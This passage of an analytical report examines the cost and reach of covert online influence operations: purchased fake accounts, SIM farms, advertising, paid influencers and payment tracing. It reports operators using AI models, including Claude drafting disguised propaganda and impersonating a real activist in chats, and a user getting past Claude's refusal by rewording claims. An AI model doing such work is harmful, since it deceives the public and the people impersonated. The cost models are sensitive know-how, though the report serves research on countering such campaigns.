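It is harder to tell which of the two figures for TikTok's surviving engagement is right. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues give 83.13% in their text but 68.13% in a table. They group TikTok with Instagram as a weak performer, which fits the higher figure, since at 68% TikTok would have done better than Facebook and VKontakte. But they also list TikTok among the platforms that improved most, which fits the lower one. Most of the engagement survived in either case.

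The team also gives the same total cost, €252, for the engagement it bought on ordinary posts and for a separate test with advertisements. In the advertising test, the ads cost €130 and the fake comments on them cost €121, so rounding could explain the missing euro. The cost of the ordinary engagement is therefore uncertain. It may be roughly €200, because the team's ten cryptocurrency payments to the sellers came to about $230. The two tests also have almost identical comment totals, 17,553 and 17,442, so the team may have counted some comments twice. These problems don't change the conclusion that a unit of engagement costs well under a cent.

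Relying on users to report fake accounts would not help much. After five weeks, the researchers reported a sample of the accounts that had delivered engagement. Facebook removed nearly a quarter of its sample within five days, but X removed only 2.5% and VKontakte 2%. These accounts had already survived the platforms' own checks, so they may have been unusually hard to identify. TikTok removed the fake activity from posts the researchers showed it, but left similar activity on the others.

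### Advertising accounts and automatic posting

A fake account that can buy advertisements is more useful to a firm than one that can only like posts, because the platform distributes the firm's material. The researchers bought accounts that were ready to advertise on Meta's platforms, TikTok and YouTube. These cost more than ordinary fake accounts, especially on YouTube, which also took the longest to approve the ads. No such accounts were on sale for X, so the researchers adapted an ordinary fake account.

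For €130, the ads received 206,234 views and 200 likes. Fake comments on the ads were much less reliable. After three days, Instagram had more than three times as many as the team had ordered, while X had about 25%, YouTube 21%, Facebook less than 1% and TikTok none. TikTok had removed only 4% of the accounts that delivered ordinary engagement, so a platform's weakness in one test doesn't mean that every other service a firm might want will work there.

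The researchers also built software to open accounts automatically. It worked on TikTok, YouTube, X and Instagram, although X and Instagram required extra steps. Facebook and Bluesky suspended the new accounts immediately. People had opened Bluesky accounts by hand without difficulty, so its defenses seem to have reacted to the automation. The team failed to automate registration on VKontakte.

Publishing was easier to automate than registration. Once the team had written the instructions, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the posts, other AI tools made pictures and videos, and a commercial scheduling service published them on all the platforms without further human work. For €10, the team could have made thousands of images or hundreds of videos. The software only had to publish on schedule, so the test did not need AI agents that talk to other users. One worker could run many accounts this way, but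 the test did not show that anyone would read the posts.

### The cost of a working account

An account is useful to a firm only while it stays open, so the price on a seller's website is a poor measure of what the account costs. A better measure is

$$C = \frac{a + h}{L}$$

where *a* is the purchase price, *h* is the cost of preparing the account and *L* is its expected life in weeks. Preparation means giving the account a believable profile, some history and perhaps some followers. *C* is the cost of having one working account for one week.

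The next table uses invented figures for the accounts' preparation and expected life. The last column shows the share of the cost that falls on the port campaign if the firm later reuses the accounts for other clients, as the Israeli firm STOIC did when it moved an account from Canadian to Indian politics.

| Case | Purchase | Preparation | Expected life | Cost per week | 60 accounts for six weeks |
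|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $0.10 | $5 | 10 weeks | $0.51 | $184 |
| Purchase price rises tenfold | $1.00 | $5 | 10 weeks | $0.60 | $216 |
| Purchase price rises to Japan's | $4.93 | $5 | 10 weeks | $0.99 | $357 |
| Accounts last half as long | $0.10 | $5 | 5 weeks | $1.02 | $367 |
| AI makes preparation cheaper | $0.10 | $1 | 10 weeks | $0.11 | $40 |
| Cheaper preparation, but accounts last half as long | $0.10 | $1 | 5 weeks | $0.22 | $79 |

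A tenfold rise in the purchase price of accounts adds only 18% to the firm's weekly cost, because preparation is most of the expense. Halving the life of the accounts doubles the cost. The verification price would have to rise about fifty-fold, from Britain's level to Japan's, to double the cost too.

The StratCom results show that an account's purchase price can be a misleading guide to the cost of using it. If each platform removes a constant fraction of the surviving accounts each week, X's 82% loss over five weeks implies an average account life of about three weeks, while TikTok's 4% loss implies more than two years. If preparing an account costs €2 on either platform, a TikTok account costs about 2 cents for each week it survives, compared with 69 cents on X, even though it costs over five times as much to buy. The true ratio of weekly costs could be very different, because the two-year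 estimate extrapolates far beyond five weeks of data and most of these accounts were for selling engagement rather than carefully prepared personas.

Engagement prices partly support this reasoning. X accounts were the second cheapest in the experiment, but a standard basket of likes, comments, views and followers cost more on X than on any other platform. Sellers who keep losing accounts have to replace them and may charge customers for the replacements. VKontakte does not fit this pattern, because it removed even more accounts than X did and the price of its basket fell.

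For an engagement seller who does no preparation (*h* = 0), a tenfold rise in the purchase price makes every account ten times as expensive. Higher phone prices should therefore hurt sellers of cheap likes more than firms that run believable personas.

Established accounts can be expensive to buy. *Exploration of the Dynamics of Buy and Sale of Social Media Accounts* (2024) examined 38,000 accounts for sale and found median asking prices of $298 on Instagram and $755 on TikTok. Some buyers are paying for an audience, and some listings are scams, so these are not prices for a bare fake account. But if the platform removed an account with a history that a firm had bought for $298, the firm would lose nearly 3,000 times the average price of an Instagram verification. Platforms had acted against only 19.7% of the accounts the study identified as fraudulent.

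Average account life also doesn't reflect the timing of removals. If Facebook removes ten of the port campaign's accounts each week, the firm can replace them gradually. If Facebook removes all 60 a week before the council vote, the firm can buy new ones within minutes, but it can't give them two months of believable history.

### Does AI help accounts last longer?

AI can extend an account's life only by preventing what would have led the platform to remove it. Suppose a platform removes 3% of a firm's accounts each week because of what they post, and 7% because they share phone numbers, devices or patterns of activity. The total is 10%, so an account lasts ten weeks on average. If perfectly varied AI text prevented every removal based on content, the average would rise to 14 weeks and the weekly cost of replacing accounts would fall by 30%. If the percentages were reversed, the average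 would rise to 33 weeks. Nobody has published this split for a real platform.

Some operations do lose posts because of their content. Odessa Journal reports that ISD found about 300 accounts linked to Matryoshka, a Kremlin-backed campaign that imitates news outlets such as the BBC. X had removed 73% of the posts that ISD detected, and TikTok and Bluesky had removed more than 90%. Experts attributed the removals to content that had become predictable for automated moderation. By contrast, TikTok removed only 4% of purchased accounts in the StratCom experiment, though that figure counts accounts rather than posts. More varied material might help a campaign like Matryoshka a lot, but it wouldn't help accounts that only like posts, because they publish no text.

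Varying the text does nothing about a shared phone number. In the Google data that *Identity Amortization* uses, groups of at least five accounts with the same number contained 58% of the abusive accounts. A platform can take advantage of this by removing the whole group when it identifies one member. Suppose it would catch each account with a probability of 5% a week. An account with its own number would last 20 weeks on average. With five accounts on one number, the chance that the platform catches at least one is

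$$1 - 0.95^5 = 0.23$$

so the group would last a little over four weeks. At $5.10 for each prepared account, the weekly cost would rise from 26 cents to $1.15, far more than the few cents that sharing the number saved.

Engagement sellers also link their customers by using the same accounts for many of them. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues examined what else their purchased accounts had promoted, and found mostly cryptocurrency scams and advertising, along with Indian politicians, criticism of Argentina's president and praise for China's military. Some of the accounts may have followed political pages just to look normal, so this doesn't show who was paying. But a platform that removes a seller's accounts for promoting a scam also removes them from any political campaign using them.

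AI may do more to hide coordination when it changes how accounts behave. For the StratCom study, the detection company Cyabra compared fake accounts from 2018–2023 with newer ones. The older accounts mostly boosted each other, while the newer ones interacted less with each other and wrote relevant comments under posts by journalists and influencers. In a discussion of Russian drones entering Polish airspace in September 2025, Cyabra classified 22% of 3,622 profiles as fake. These findings are good evidence that some operators have changed their tactics, but Cyabra did not measure how long the accounts survived. It also relied partly on its own system to identify fake profiles, so it would have missed any that fooled both the system and its analysts.

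The StratCom researchers compared how fast purchased engagement arrived on AI-generated and human-made posts. It came faster for the AI posts on X and Instagram, and faster for the human ones on Facebook, YouTube and VKontakte. The researchers treat slow delivery as a sign that a platform is resisting manipulation, but a seller could also be slow for its own reasons. The mixed results don't suggest a general advantage for AI.

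The larger benefit to a firm is probably cheaper preparation. A model can write a biography and two months of ordinary posts about football for almost nothing, so the hypothetical budgets, which assume no saving on accounts, would understate the saving for firms that run personas. In the invented figures, cutting preparation from $5 to $1 saves much more than keeping an account alive for four more weeks. The firm also loses less work when an account is removed. But building the account's history still takes two months, so a firm that expects removals has to prepare spare accounts in advance.

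### SIM-farm bans and police seizures

The British government announced its plan to ban SIM farms in April 2025, in *Major step for fraud prevention with landmark ban on SIM farms*. The ban became law on April 29, 2026, as part of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, and took effect six months later. Several accounts wrongly date it to 2025. The University of Cambridge wrote that Britain passed the law in April 2025, and Min, in *Cheap online fake accounts make misinformation a ‘thriving underground market’, study finds*, also described SIM farms as already illegal.

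A SIM farm is equipment that can use five or more SIM cards at once or interchangeably (Jackson, 2026, *Vodafone UK and NCA help police smash criminal SIM farm networks*). Possessing or supplying one without a good reason is an offense, though the Home Office's *HO IA 1010 Measures Impacting on Business* also describes a defense for people who have carried out adequate checks. Courts in England and Wales can fine an offender any amount, while those in Scotland and Northern Ireland can go no higher than £5,000. The Home Office's *Possession and supply of SIM farms* (2026) gives police and the public guidance on legitimate uses.

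The government's main target is fraud, but its announcement also mentioned criminals who use SIM farms to set up "verified" accounts in large numbers. *VodafoneThree helps police crack down on SIM farms* (Baldock, 2026) reports the first big success police publicized as the ban took effect, the arrest of eight people with the help of information from a mobile operator. Officers also seized cash and equipment, and found the details of over a million stolen payment cards. The suspects were allegedly sending scam texts. Nothing in the case links them to an influence firm, though the same equipment can receive verification codes.

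Britain has other measures against the misuse of phone numbers. Mobile News' *Ofcom orders tougher anti-scam measures for UK mobile operators* describes limits on how many texts a pay-as-you-go SIM can send. These limits should do little to stop the resale of verification codes, because sellers need to receive texts, not send them. Pressure on the companies that supply numbers could matter more, because sellers can still rent virtual numbers when devices are banned. In October 2026 the regulator Ofcom fined the telecoms provider Tismi £437,500 for failing to prevent scammers from misusing its numbers, according to Jackson (2026), in *Ofcom fines Tismi £437,500 for failure to prevent misuse*.

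No one has yet published a measured effect of the British ban on prices, and it has been in force for only about five weeks. Researchers could use the Cambridge index to estimate one by comparing Britain with similar countries:

$$\text{Effect} = (\text{UK}_{\text{after}} - \text{UK}_{\text{before}}) - (\text{Others}_{\text{after}} - \text{Others}_{\text{before}})$$

If the British price rose from 10 to 15 cents while prices elsewhere rose from 10 to 12, the estimated effect of the ban would be 3 cents. Researchers would also have to check whether sellers had moved customers to neighboring countries, which would raise prices there and hide part of the effect. The StratCom team found that the lowest verification prices on YouTube, Facebook and Instagram rose between 2024 and 2025, but the ban can't have caused this because it did not yet exist.

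Russia's ban on registering accounts on behalf of others led sellers to suspend verifications with Russian numbers as of September 2025, but sellers based in Russia continued to offer numbers from other countries. At the average prices before the ban, a firm that had used Russian numbers to open Facebook accounts could have switched to British ones for 2 cents more each.

On platforms that hide phone numbers, what a firm pays for accounts depends largely on the cheapest country whose numbers are still on sale. A ban in one country can have more effect on WhatsApp and Telegram, where a firm needs numbers from the place it is targeting. If British numbers became as expensive as Japanese ones, 1,000 WhatsApp accounts that looked British might cost thousands of dollars more, while 1,000 Facebook accounts posing as British voters might cost about the same as before.

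## How do paid campaigns reach real audiences, and does AI help?

A fake account that survives for years is worth little to a client if only other fake accounts see its posts. Dashboards count views, likes and comments, not people. Suppose the port operator's dashboard shows *V* views, of which the firm bought *B*. If a fraction *t* of the remaining views came from residents of the city, and each resident saw the material *f* times on average, then reach is

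$$N = \frac{(V - B)\,t}{f}$$

The campaign got 50,000 views, of which 30,000 were bought. Half of the remaining 20,000 came from outside the city, and the other 10,000 came from residents at five views each, so the campaign reached 2,000 residents. Buying another 100,000 views would triple the total on the dashboard but reach no more residents, unless the platform's ranking system counted the bought views as real popularity.

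A firm without its own audience has to get access to someone else's, and it has six main ways to do so.

| Route | Who controls access | What the firm pays for | What AI can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation systems | The platform | Many attempts | Make each attempt cheaper |
| Replies under popular posts | The platform and the post's author | Accounts | Write relevant replies quickly |
| Advertisements | The platform's ad reviewers | Each display | Make text and pictures |
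| Hired influencers | The influencer | Access to followers | Draft scripts or imitate an influencer |
| Established media | Editors, owners and governments | Placement or running costs | Write, translate and pitch |
| Search engines and chatbots | Search and AI companies | Pages that software will find | Produce many pages |

### Who saw Russian posts in 2016

The most detailed measurement of an operation's reach covers the Internet Research Agency's activity on Twitter before the 2016 US election. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, followed 1,496 American Twitter users. The polling company YouGov surveyed them three times between April and late October 2016, then asked after the election how they had voted. The researchers also collected 1.2 billion posts from the accounts these people followed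 and searched them for posts by accounts that Twitter later linked to foreign influence campaigns.

About 63% of users had at least one Russian post in their feeds, which suggests that the operation could have reached 32 million Americans. But 1% of respondents accounted for 70% of the exposures, and 10% accounted for 98%. One percent of this sample is 15 people, who must each have had about 30,000 Russian posts in their feed over eight months. In the last month of the campaign, the average respondent had about four Russian posts a day and the median respondent had none, compared with an average of 106 posts from national news media and 35 from politicians.

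The operation also mostly reached people who already agreed with it. Strong Republicans had about nine times as many Russian posts in their feeds as Democrats or independents did.

The researchers found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in people's positions on eight issues, their sense of how far apart the candidates were, or their votes. They estimated that exposure changed Trump's vote by −0.18 percentage points, with a 90% interval from −1.15 to 0.78. The estimate applies only to Twitter users, who were about 21% of American adults, so even the top of that range would have moved the overall margin by only about a third of a point. Trump won Wisconsin by 0.77 points. This calculation assumes that every extra Trump voter switched from Clinton, which moves the margin by two votes.

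This is good evidence against a large direct effect, but it has limits. The researchers knew which posts could have appeared in a person's feed, but not which ones the person saw. They relied on Twitter's list of Russian accounts and did not study other platforms or Russia's hacking. People were not randomly assigned to see the posts, and the estimates depend heavily on a few very exposed users, so the same posts might have had a different effect on undecided voters. Eady and colleagues also suggest that the operation's largest effect may have been to convince Americans that it had worked.

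What AI could add depends more on how the posts spread. By election day, 75% to 80% of exposures came from retweets, mostly by ordinary accounts that people already followed. Just 1% of the Russian accounts produced 89% of the exposures. Using a language model to double the number of accounts in the other 99% would have raised exposure by only about 11%, if the new accounts had performed like the old ones. A model would have helped much more if it had made people more likely to retweet the posts.

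### Doppelgänger's advertisements

Advertising lets a firm reach people without waiting for retweets, because the platform sells it space in the feeds of people it chooses. According to CheckFirst, the Social Design Agency's leaked screenshots of Facebook's advertising tool show that it paid at least $48,000 for the Doppelgänger campaign's advertisements between May and July 2022. They were displayed 15.2 million times and got 74,000 clicks, at about 65 cents a click. Reaching 1,000 accounts cost an average of $3.22, and 0.57% of the users reached clicked on the link. One advertisement aimed at Italy reached 71,677 users for $321.90 and got 222 clicks.

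The figures for later advertisements are less certain because the researchers had no record of costs or clicks and assumed that the 2022 rates still applied. The study's summary gives 123,000 clicks, but its body gives about 192,000, which would reduce the cost per click from $2.75 to $1.72.

Meta controlled this route because it reviewed advertisements before showing them. The agency got past this review with at least 170 fake accounts. According to a summary from the Social Science Research Council, the research organization Reset Tech found that some networks of automatically created accounts had served both Doppelgänger and scam campaigns. On October 9, 2023, two days after Hamas attacked Israel, Meta approved advertisements that falsely accused Ukraine of selling weapons to terrorists. They reached more than 237,000 accounts in France and Germany. At the 2022 rate, reaching that many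 accounts would have cost about $760.

AI could reduce only a small part of this expense. Minutes of a June 2023 meeting mention using ChatGPT to make memes and cartoons. The researchers matched 76 of the agency's own cartoons to 360 advertisements, an average of nearly five advertisements per cartoon. If the later campaign's roughly 8,000 advertisements cost about $331,000, as estimated in the body of the study, Meta charged about $41 for each. If an artist charged $20 for a cartoon used in five advertisements, the art would add about $4 to each one, so free cartoons would save about 9% of the combined cost.

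A model might help more by rewording advertisements that Meta would otherwise reject. By June 2024 the agency's staff believed that political advertising had become impossible in Germany, though they still saw "loopholes" in France, Italy and Poland. They discussed using less political content, including pictures of celebrities, and the campaign began replacing ordinary letters in its advertisements with similar-looking characters. The notes from one meeting include the line "our content is cats". If the agency had to remove most of the politics to get an advertisement approved, it was paying to reach people with little of the client's message.

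### Tenet Media and the price of a famous voice

Hiring influencers lets a client reach people who already trust the speaker. The largest documented covert purchase of this kind appears in a 2024 indictment. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two RT Employees Indicted for Covertly Funding and Directing U.S. Company*, the Russian state broadcaster RT secretly sent about $9.7 million to an American video company between October 2023 and August 2024. CBS News' *U.S. says Russia funded media company that paid right-wing influencers* identifies the company as Tenet Media. The allegations had not been proved in court when prosecutors published them.

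Two of the commentators Tenet hired had more than 2.4 million and 1.3 million YouTube subscribers. The indictment alleges that the company's founders and the RT employees deceived both about where the money came from. One influencer's contract provided $400,000 a month and a $100,000 signing bonus, according to ABC News' *Right-wing influencers were duped to work for covert Russian influence operation*.

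Tenet published nearly 2,000 videos, which received more than 16 million views on YouTube, or about 8,000 each. That is low for such well-known commentators, but subscribers don't automatically follow a commentator to a new channel. RT paid about $600 for every thousand YouTube views, nearly 190 times what Doppelgänger paid to reach a thousand accounts. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because Tenet also posted on TikTok, Instagram and X, and people can spend much longer on a video than on an advertisement.

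RT also paid for some control over what American commentators said. An RT employee using a false name allegedly asked one of Tenet's founders to blame Ukraine and the United States for a terrorist attack in Moscow. A language model could have written the scripts, but RT would still have needed commentators whom millions of people already knew.

Campaigns can also hire influencers for less money. DFRLab, a research group that tracks influence campaigns, linked X accounts that attacked Zelenskyy in May 2025 to a South African marketplace for paid influencers. The same accounts had already promoted pro-Russian messages in another campaign.

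### Paid influencers in the 2026 elections

One in five Americans, and 37% of those under 30, regularly get news from influencers (Weber 2026, *How to Close the Federal Election Commission's Dark Money Loophole*). Federal rules don't require influencers to disclose payments from campaigns. Paying an influencer openly is advertising, but hiding the payment makes the influencer's support for the candidate look independent.

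California requires campaigns to report payments made through intermediaries, so unusually detailed prices are available for its 2026 primary for governor. Tom Steyer, a billionaire Democrat, paid 17 influencers at least $5,000 each, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Political campaigns are quietly paying influencers to support candidates* (2026). One of them, who had more than 14 million TikTok followers, received $400,000. Steyer's campaign said it had hired him as a strategic adviser and that the posts were "on his own initiative" (Net Influencer's *California gubernatorial candidate Tom Steyer faces complaint over undisclosed influencer payments*). A rival candidate, Katie Porter, paid $25,000 for what appeared to be a single post by someone with 9.5 million followers.

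Steyer's campaign also paid many people with almost no followers. It agreed to pay more than $870,000 to a digital agency that recruited creators to post daily videos, according to CalMatters' *Can you trust that post about Tom Steyer?*. The agency first offered $10 a video and later $1,000 a month. One creator posted 34 times in ten days from accounts with fewer than two dozen followers, and none of the posts got more than 1,100 views. CalMatters suggests the campaign was buying the impression of grassroots support as well as views.

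The next table compares these prices with the prices of the advertisements that Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues ran from purchased accounts. The audience counts measure different things, so a lower price doesn't necessarily mean better value.

| Purchase | What the audience count measures | Cost per thousand |
|---|---|---|
| StratCom's test advertisements, 2025 | Views | €0.63 |
| Porter's single post, 2026 | Followers, who may not have seen the post | $2.63 |
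| Doppelgänger's advertisements, 2022 | Accounts reached | $3.22 |
| Steyer's small creators at $10 a video, 2026 | Views of one video | At least $9 |
| Tenet Media, 2023–24 | YouTube views | About $600 |

If only a tenth of the 9.5 million followers saw the post for Porter, the cost was $26 per thousand viewers. Neither the influencer nor the campaign fully controls that fraction, because TikTok decides who sees the video.

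Austin (2026) reports in *Trump was reelected off a big boost from bro-podcasters* that Steyer spent more than $215 million of his own money and lost. NPR's *Campaigns are embracing influencers, but internet stardom doesn't always win votes* uses his defeat as an example of how hard it is to turn online views into votes. He might have done even worse without the influencers, so his defeat doesn't show that they had no effect.

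One influencer's experience suggests why campaigns keep paying influencers. Shaka Smith, who has more than 700,000 Instagram followers, had not chosen a candidate until a trusted friend recommended looking into Steyer. The campaign had paid the friend to post about Steyer. Smith then made two paid posts, both with a disclosure, and thought they had influenced followers who "kind of trust my voice". This is his impression, but the friend's recommendation depended on a friendship that the campaign could not have created by writing better text.

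Real influencers can also refuse a job or expose the client. A creator in San Francisco turned down Steyer's offer because she opposes billionaires in politics. Another, in Michigan, was uncomfortable with an offer that barred any mention of the group paying for the videos, and reporters later reviewed the emails. A synthetic influencer, an invented person whose pictures, voice and scripts come from AI, can't back out or forward an email to a journalist. That is an advantage for a secretive client, even if the influencer starts with no followers.

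### Radio Lengo Songo

Anthropic found that the influence operations in its 2026 report reached the largest real audiences where state media distributed the material. Its clearest example is Radio Lengo Songo, an FM station in the Central African Republic. The Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organization, created and funded the station in 2017.

Radio Lengo Songo could already start a regional news story in 2024. On May 29, it published a photograph of Joseph Figueira, a Belgian-Portuguese consultant for an American aid organization, under a headline about the arrest of an "American spy". All Eyes on Wagner's *Manufacturing enemies* (2026) describes this as the first article in a "media storm" in the country and the wider region, and says the account in leaked files from Politology differs from the published story.

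Politology, called "the Company" in its leaked budgets, was Wagner's influence branch, and Russia's foreign intelligence service later took control of it. In the month of the spy story, Politology set aside the nearly $100,000 that went partly to the station (spelled "Lengo Sengo" by Forbidden Stories).

Anthropic later banned a Russian-speaking user in Bangui, the country's capital, whom it assessed to be Politology's local media coordinator. The user chose the topics and talking points, and Claude turned them into briefings, radio scripts, graphics and posts that supported Russia and attacked France. The user also told Claude to remove traits that might reveal the text as AI-generated, so it would seem to come from a local journalist.

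Claude also helped manage the station's staff. It drafted contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia, and the operators used it to score employees' articles and recommend whom to keep or fire. The station therefore still had human writers, and AI made it easier to supervise them. The user also wanted Claude to name real people as militants, to provoke action by the security forces. Claude refused, and the user then attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead.

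The station broadcast the operation's material every day, Telegram channels amplified it, and local news outlets carried it. The operators also got airtime on the national broadcaster in exchange for places on SputnikPro, a Russian training program for foreign journalists. These arrangements relied on the station, contacts at other outlets and something to offer them in return, none of which came from Claude.

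Access to a model was cheap by comparison. All Eyes on Wagner's *The SVR arms Politology with ChatGPT and Claude* (2026) describes invoices from April and May 2026 for basic ChatGPT and Claude subscriptions, each a little over €20 a month, and traces them to a Politology coordinator in the Central African Republic. OpenAI said the related ChatGPT accounts were mostly used to translate and summarize press reviews about the country and to do research. Anthropic did not name the user it banned, so the Claude invoice may not be that user's. Even if the operation's monthly budget had fallen by 90% since May 2024, the two subscriptions would have cost less than 1% of it.

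Anthropic did not report how many people listened, so its finding about state media is stronger evidence of access to an audience than of the audience's size. The finding also can't show that Claude increased the station's reach.

By contrast, the French agency LKM's material stayed within its own websites and X accounts. In the first few weeks, most of the fake personas following those accounts had ties to the Democratic Republic of Congo, so the follower counts were poor evidence of an audience. BBS Bilisim's fake Malaysian news outlet had only one video on its YouTube channel. Both companies had automated their writing but still needed an outlet with real readers or viewers.

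### Paying journalists directly

A client without its own media outlet can pay journalists who work for one. Ephrem Yalike, a journalist in the Central African Republic, earned more from three pro-Russian articles at $50 each than from a usual month's work, according to Forbidden Stories. Each $50 bought the Russians an article, a local author and a place to publish it. If a model had written the article for two cents, they would still have needed the local author and the place to publish. The saving could be larger in Argentina, where the Company paid up to $2,500 for a piece, but only if editors charged less for articles that arrived finished.

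The Company claimed that a forged British letter about Namibia's 2024 election reached 1.7 million people on social media. The figure comes from the Company's own reports, whose writers ignored failures and claimed credit for other organizations' work. An official denial of the letter is better evidence that it spread, though it doesn't show how many people saw it. A language model could have drafted the one-page letter, but forging it was not a major expense.

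### Search engines and chatbots

A firm can also publish material for people to find through online searches. LKM told Claude to link each new article to three or four others on the same site, and Anthropic concluded that the agency had designed the articles to rank higher in search engines. The same pages might also reach people through chatbots that search the web before answering.

The search or AI company controls this route, because its software selects which pages to use. If *Q* people ask a relevant question and a fraction *c* of the answers repeat the planted claim, the claim reaches at most *Q* × *c* people. For example, if 1,000 residents ask a chatbot about the port terminal and 2% of the answers repeat the firm's story, the story reaches at most 20 of them. Publishing ten times as many pages helps only if it raises *c*. Raising *c* should be easier for an obscure local terminal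 than for a presidential candidate, because thousands of other pages about the candidate already exist.

AI removes more of the cost on this route than on most others, because the firm needs pages that software can find rather than an author with followers. A model can write those pages for about two cents each, though copying is almost as cheap.

Engagement counts could miss people who get an article's content from a chatbot, because they don't need to visit the original page or like it. We therefore can't infer from the low engagement with LKM's articles how often search engines or chatbots used them.

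### Could AI build its own audience?

AI may be able to do more than the cases so far show, because most of these operators used it to write material and then looked for places to publish it. A more ambitious firm could use AI to test thousands of videos, run synthetic influencers and join conversations as they happen. It might then build an audience without hiring people who already have one.

Testing many videos has the best economic case. Companies such as SideShift, which Steyer's supporters used, pay little-known people to make hundreds of similar posts in the hope that one goes viral. Suppose that each video has a 0.2% chance. The probability that at least one of 500 succeeds is

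$$1 - 0.998^{500} = 0.63$$

At $10 a video, this 63% chance costs $5,000 with human creators. At Doublespeed's lowest price of $2.50 a post, 500 AI-made videos would cost $1,250. The AI videos are four times as cost-effective if they are just as likely to go viral, but the human creators are the better purchase if the AI videos are less than a quarter as likely to do so.

The calculation also assumes that each video succeeds or fails independently. If TikTok recognizes the 500 videos as copies of one another, it can stop all of them together. AI can help by making the videos less alike, but it can't make people interested in the candidate.

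The creator whose 34 videos for Steyer never passed 1,100 views made too few to show whether such videos can go viral. If each had a 1% chance, there would still be a 71% chance that none of the 34 did. SideShift's human creators can pretend to be locals, as a synthetic influencer would. One woman who made videos for Steyer later posed as a Michigan resident, complaining about the cost of living "here in Michigan", and then as a Wisconsin resident, although records show that she lives in Missouri. She didn't need AI for this deception, but it could have made each character look and sound different.

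Anthropic found synthetic influencers in an operation it linked to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition group. The operators created AI avatars that looked like average Iranians, animated them and gave them Persian voices to promote the group's political plan. The network's Instagram accounts avoided naming the group in their first posts so that the propaganda would look like neutral news. Anthropic could not confirm how much authentic engagement the accounts received.

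The same Iranian operation used AI in live conversations. The operators gave Claude about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist so it could copy the activist's style, then had it talk to the activist's contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not realize AI was involved. The impersonating accounts also sent an invented breaking-news headline to more than 30 people at once. AI removed a constraint here, because few people could imitate someone convincingly in dozens of conversations at the same time. But the contacts were willing to talk because they thought they knew the person, so the operation again relied on an audience someone else had built.

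A firm can reach real people without a stolen identity by replying to strangers' posts. Suppose that 100,000 people see a politician's post, 5% of them open the replies, and 10% of those see the firm's comment. The comment reaches 500 people at almost no cost. A model can read the post and reply within seconds, which might put the comment near the top before many others have replied. But a second comment under the same post will mostly reach the same 500 people, and the politician can hide both.

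Researchers could measure how many people see such replies if they had data from the platforms. If a platform published a list of the AI-run accounts it had removed, as Twitter did with the Russian accounts, researchers could use Eady and colleagues' method and look for those accounts in volunteers' feeds. They would also need to record which replies each volunteer opened, because a list of followed accounts would miss strangers' comments under other people's posts.

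## Can payment controls, sanctions and seizures stop a firm?

Accounts, advertisements and influencers all cost money, so a government might stop a firm by blocking its payments. A campaign involves at least three kinds of payment, and different parties handle each kind.

| Payment | Who can see it | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|
| Client to firm | The client's bank and the firm's bank | Either bank, or a government with power over one of them |
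| Firm to suppliers and workers | Banks, card companies, cryptocurrency exchanges and the suppliers | Each of them, but only for the payments it handles |
| Firm to platforms for advertising | The platform and the firm's bank or card company | Either one |

Suppose the port operator pays its firm $100,000 for "community outreach". The banks see one registered company paying another for an ordinary service, and they can't tell from the payment that the firm will invent residents. The firm then buys verification codes with cryptocurrency, pays a writer and spends $5,000 on Facebook advertisements. Facebook sees the advertisements and the payment for them, but it doesn't know about the port operator.

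If the client is the Russian government and the firm is in Moscow, the client's payment to the firm can stay inside Russia, where foreign banks and courts can't block it. They can act only against what the firm buys abroad.

A firm that translated with a language model would leave fewer invoices for investigators to find. A US Department of Justice affidavit mentions at least 27 translation invoices, worth thousands of dollars, among the records of Russia's Social Design Agency. The file names on one invoice from December 2023 matched headlines on fake versions of *The Washington Post* and Fox News, which helped the FBI connect the agency to the sites.

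### Ten cryptocurrency payments

In the NATO StratCom experiment, Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues paid ten sellers a total of about $230 in cryptocurrency in a single day. Latvia's Financial Intelligence Unit, a government office that analyzes suspicious payments, tried to trace the ten payments but could follow only four to a seller's wallet.

The other six could not be traced beyond pooled wallets, in which an exchange or payment company keeps many customers' money together. Suppose ten people each send $23 to such a wallet, which later sends $150 to one address and $80 to another. The blockchain, the public record of cryptocurrency transfers, shows all twelve transfers, but only the company's private records can link a particular person's $23 to either address.

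Two of the six untraced payments were in Bitcoin and went to addresses linked to Cryptomus, a payment company that combined them with other people's money. The other four were in the cryptocurrency Polygon and first passed through addresses that the sellers used only once. Two of these then went to Cryptomus and two to Heleket, an exchange with limited regulatory oversight and unclear identity checks.

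The four traceable payments were made in Tether, a dollar-linked currency, and went to deposit addresses at Binance, a large exchange. Tracing software linked two of these addresses to sellers, and the analysts inferred the other two from the pattern of payments. The table shows what each address had received by the end of October 2025. The labels suggest where the sellers were, but nobody verified this.

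| Seller | Months covered | Payments received | Total | Average per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RU1 | 26 | 681 | $265,261 | $10,202 |
| UK2 | 28 | 1,307 | $123,714 | $4,418 |
| US1 | 30 | 42 | $36,152 | $1,205 |
| UK1 | 10 | 77 | $7,808 | $781 |

RU1 received its payments between September 2023 and October 2025, according to the study's detailed analysis, although its summary gives November 2023 to November 2025. Most of the money came through Cryptomus, so one payment could combine many customers' orders, and we can't tell how many customers RU1 had. The totals may be too low, because a seller can open new addresses in seconds. RU1's receipts fell sharply after 2024, a year with many elections. That could mean political customers had left, or only that RU1 had started using another address.

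These sellers are small retailers. The Russian network known as the Company spent about $750,000 a month on influence projects, so everything RU1 received in 26 months would have paid for only 11 days of that work. The experiment also selected sellers who accept small orders from strangers, and a full-service firm does not need to take payment that way.

All ten payments nevertheless ended up at Binance, Cryptomus or Heleket. A government that could make those three companies identify their customers might learn who all ten sellers were. It might have legal grounds to ask Binance about RU1, whose operator probably works from Russia. EU sanctions already barred companies from providing cryptocurrency wallets to people living in Russia, and the EU widened the ban to other cryptocurrency services on October 24, 2025. RU1's address received another payment six days later. Whether Binance broke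 the rules depends on who owned the account and which of Binance's legal entities served it, and the study could not establish either.

### The campaign against spam sellers

Researchers have tested whether closing payment accounts can stop an online trade, though the sellers they studied offered counterfeit drugs and software. In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues collected nearly a billion web addresses from spam emails over three months and made more than 100 purchases from the advertised sites to find which part of the business had the fewest substitutes.

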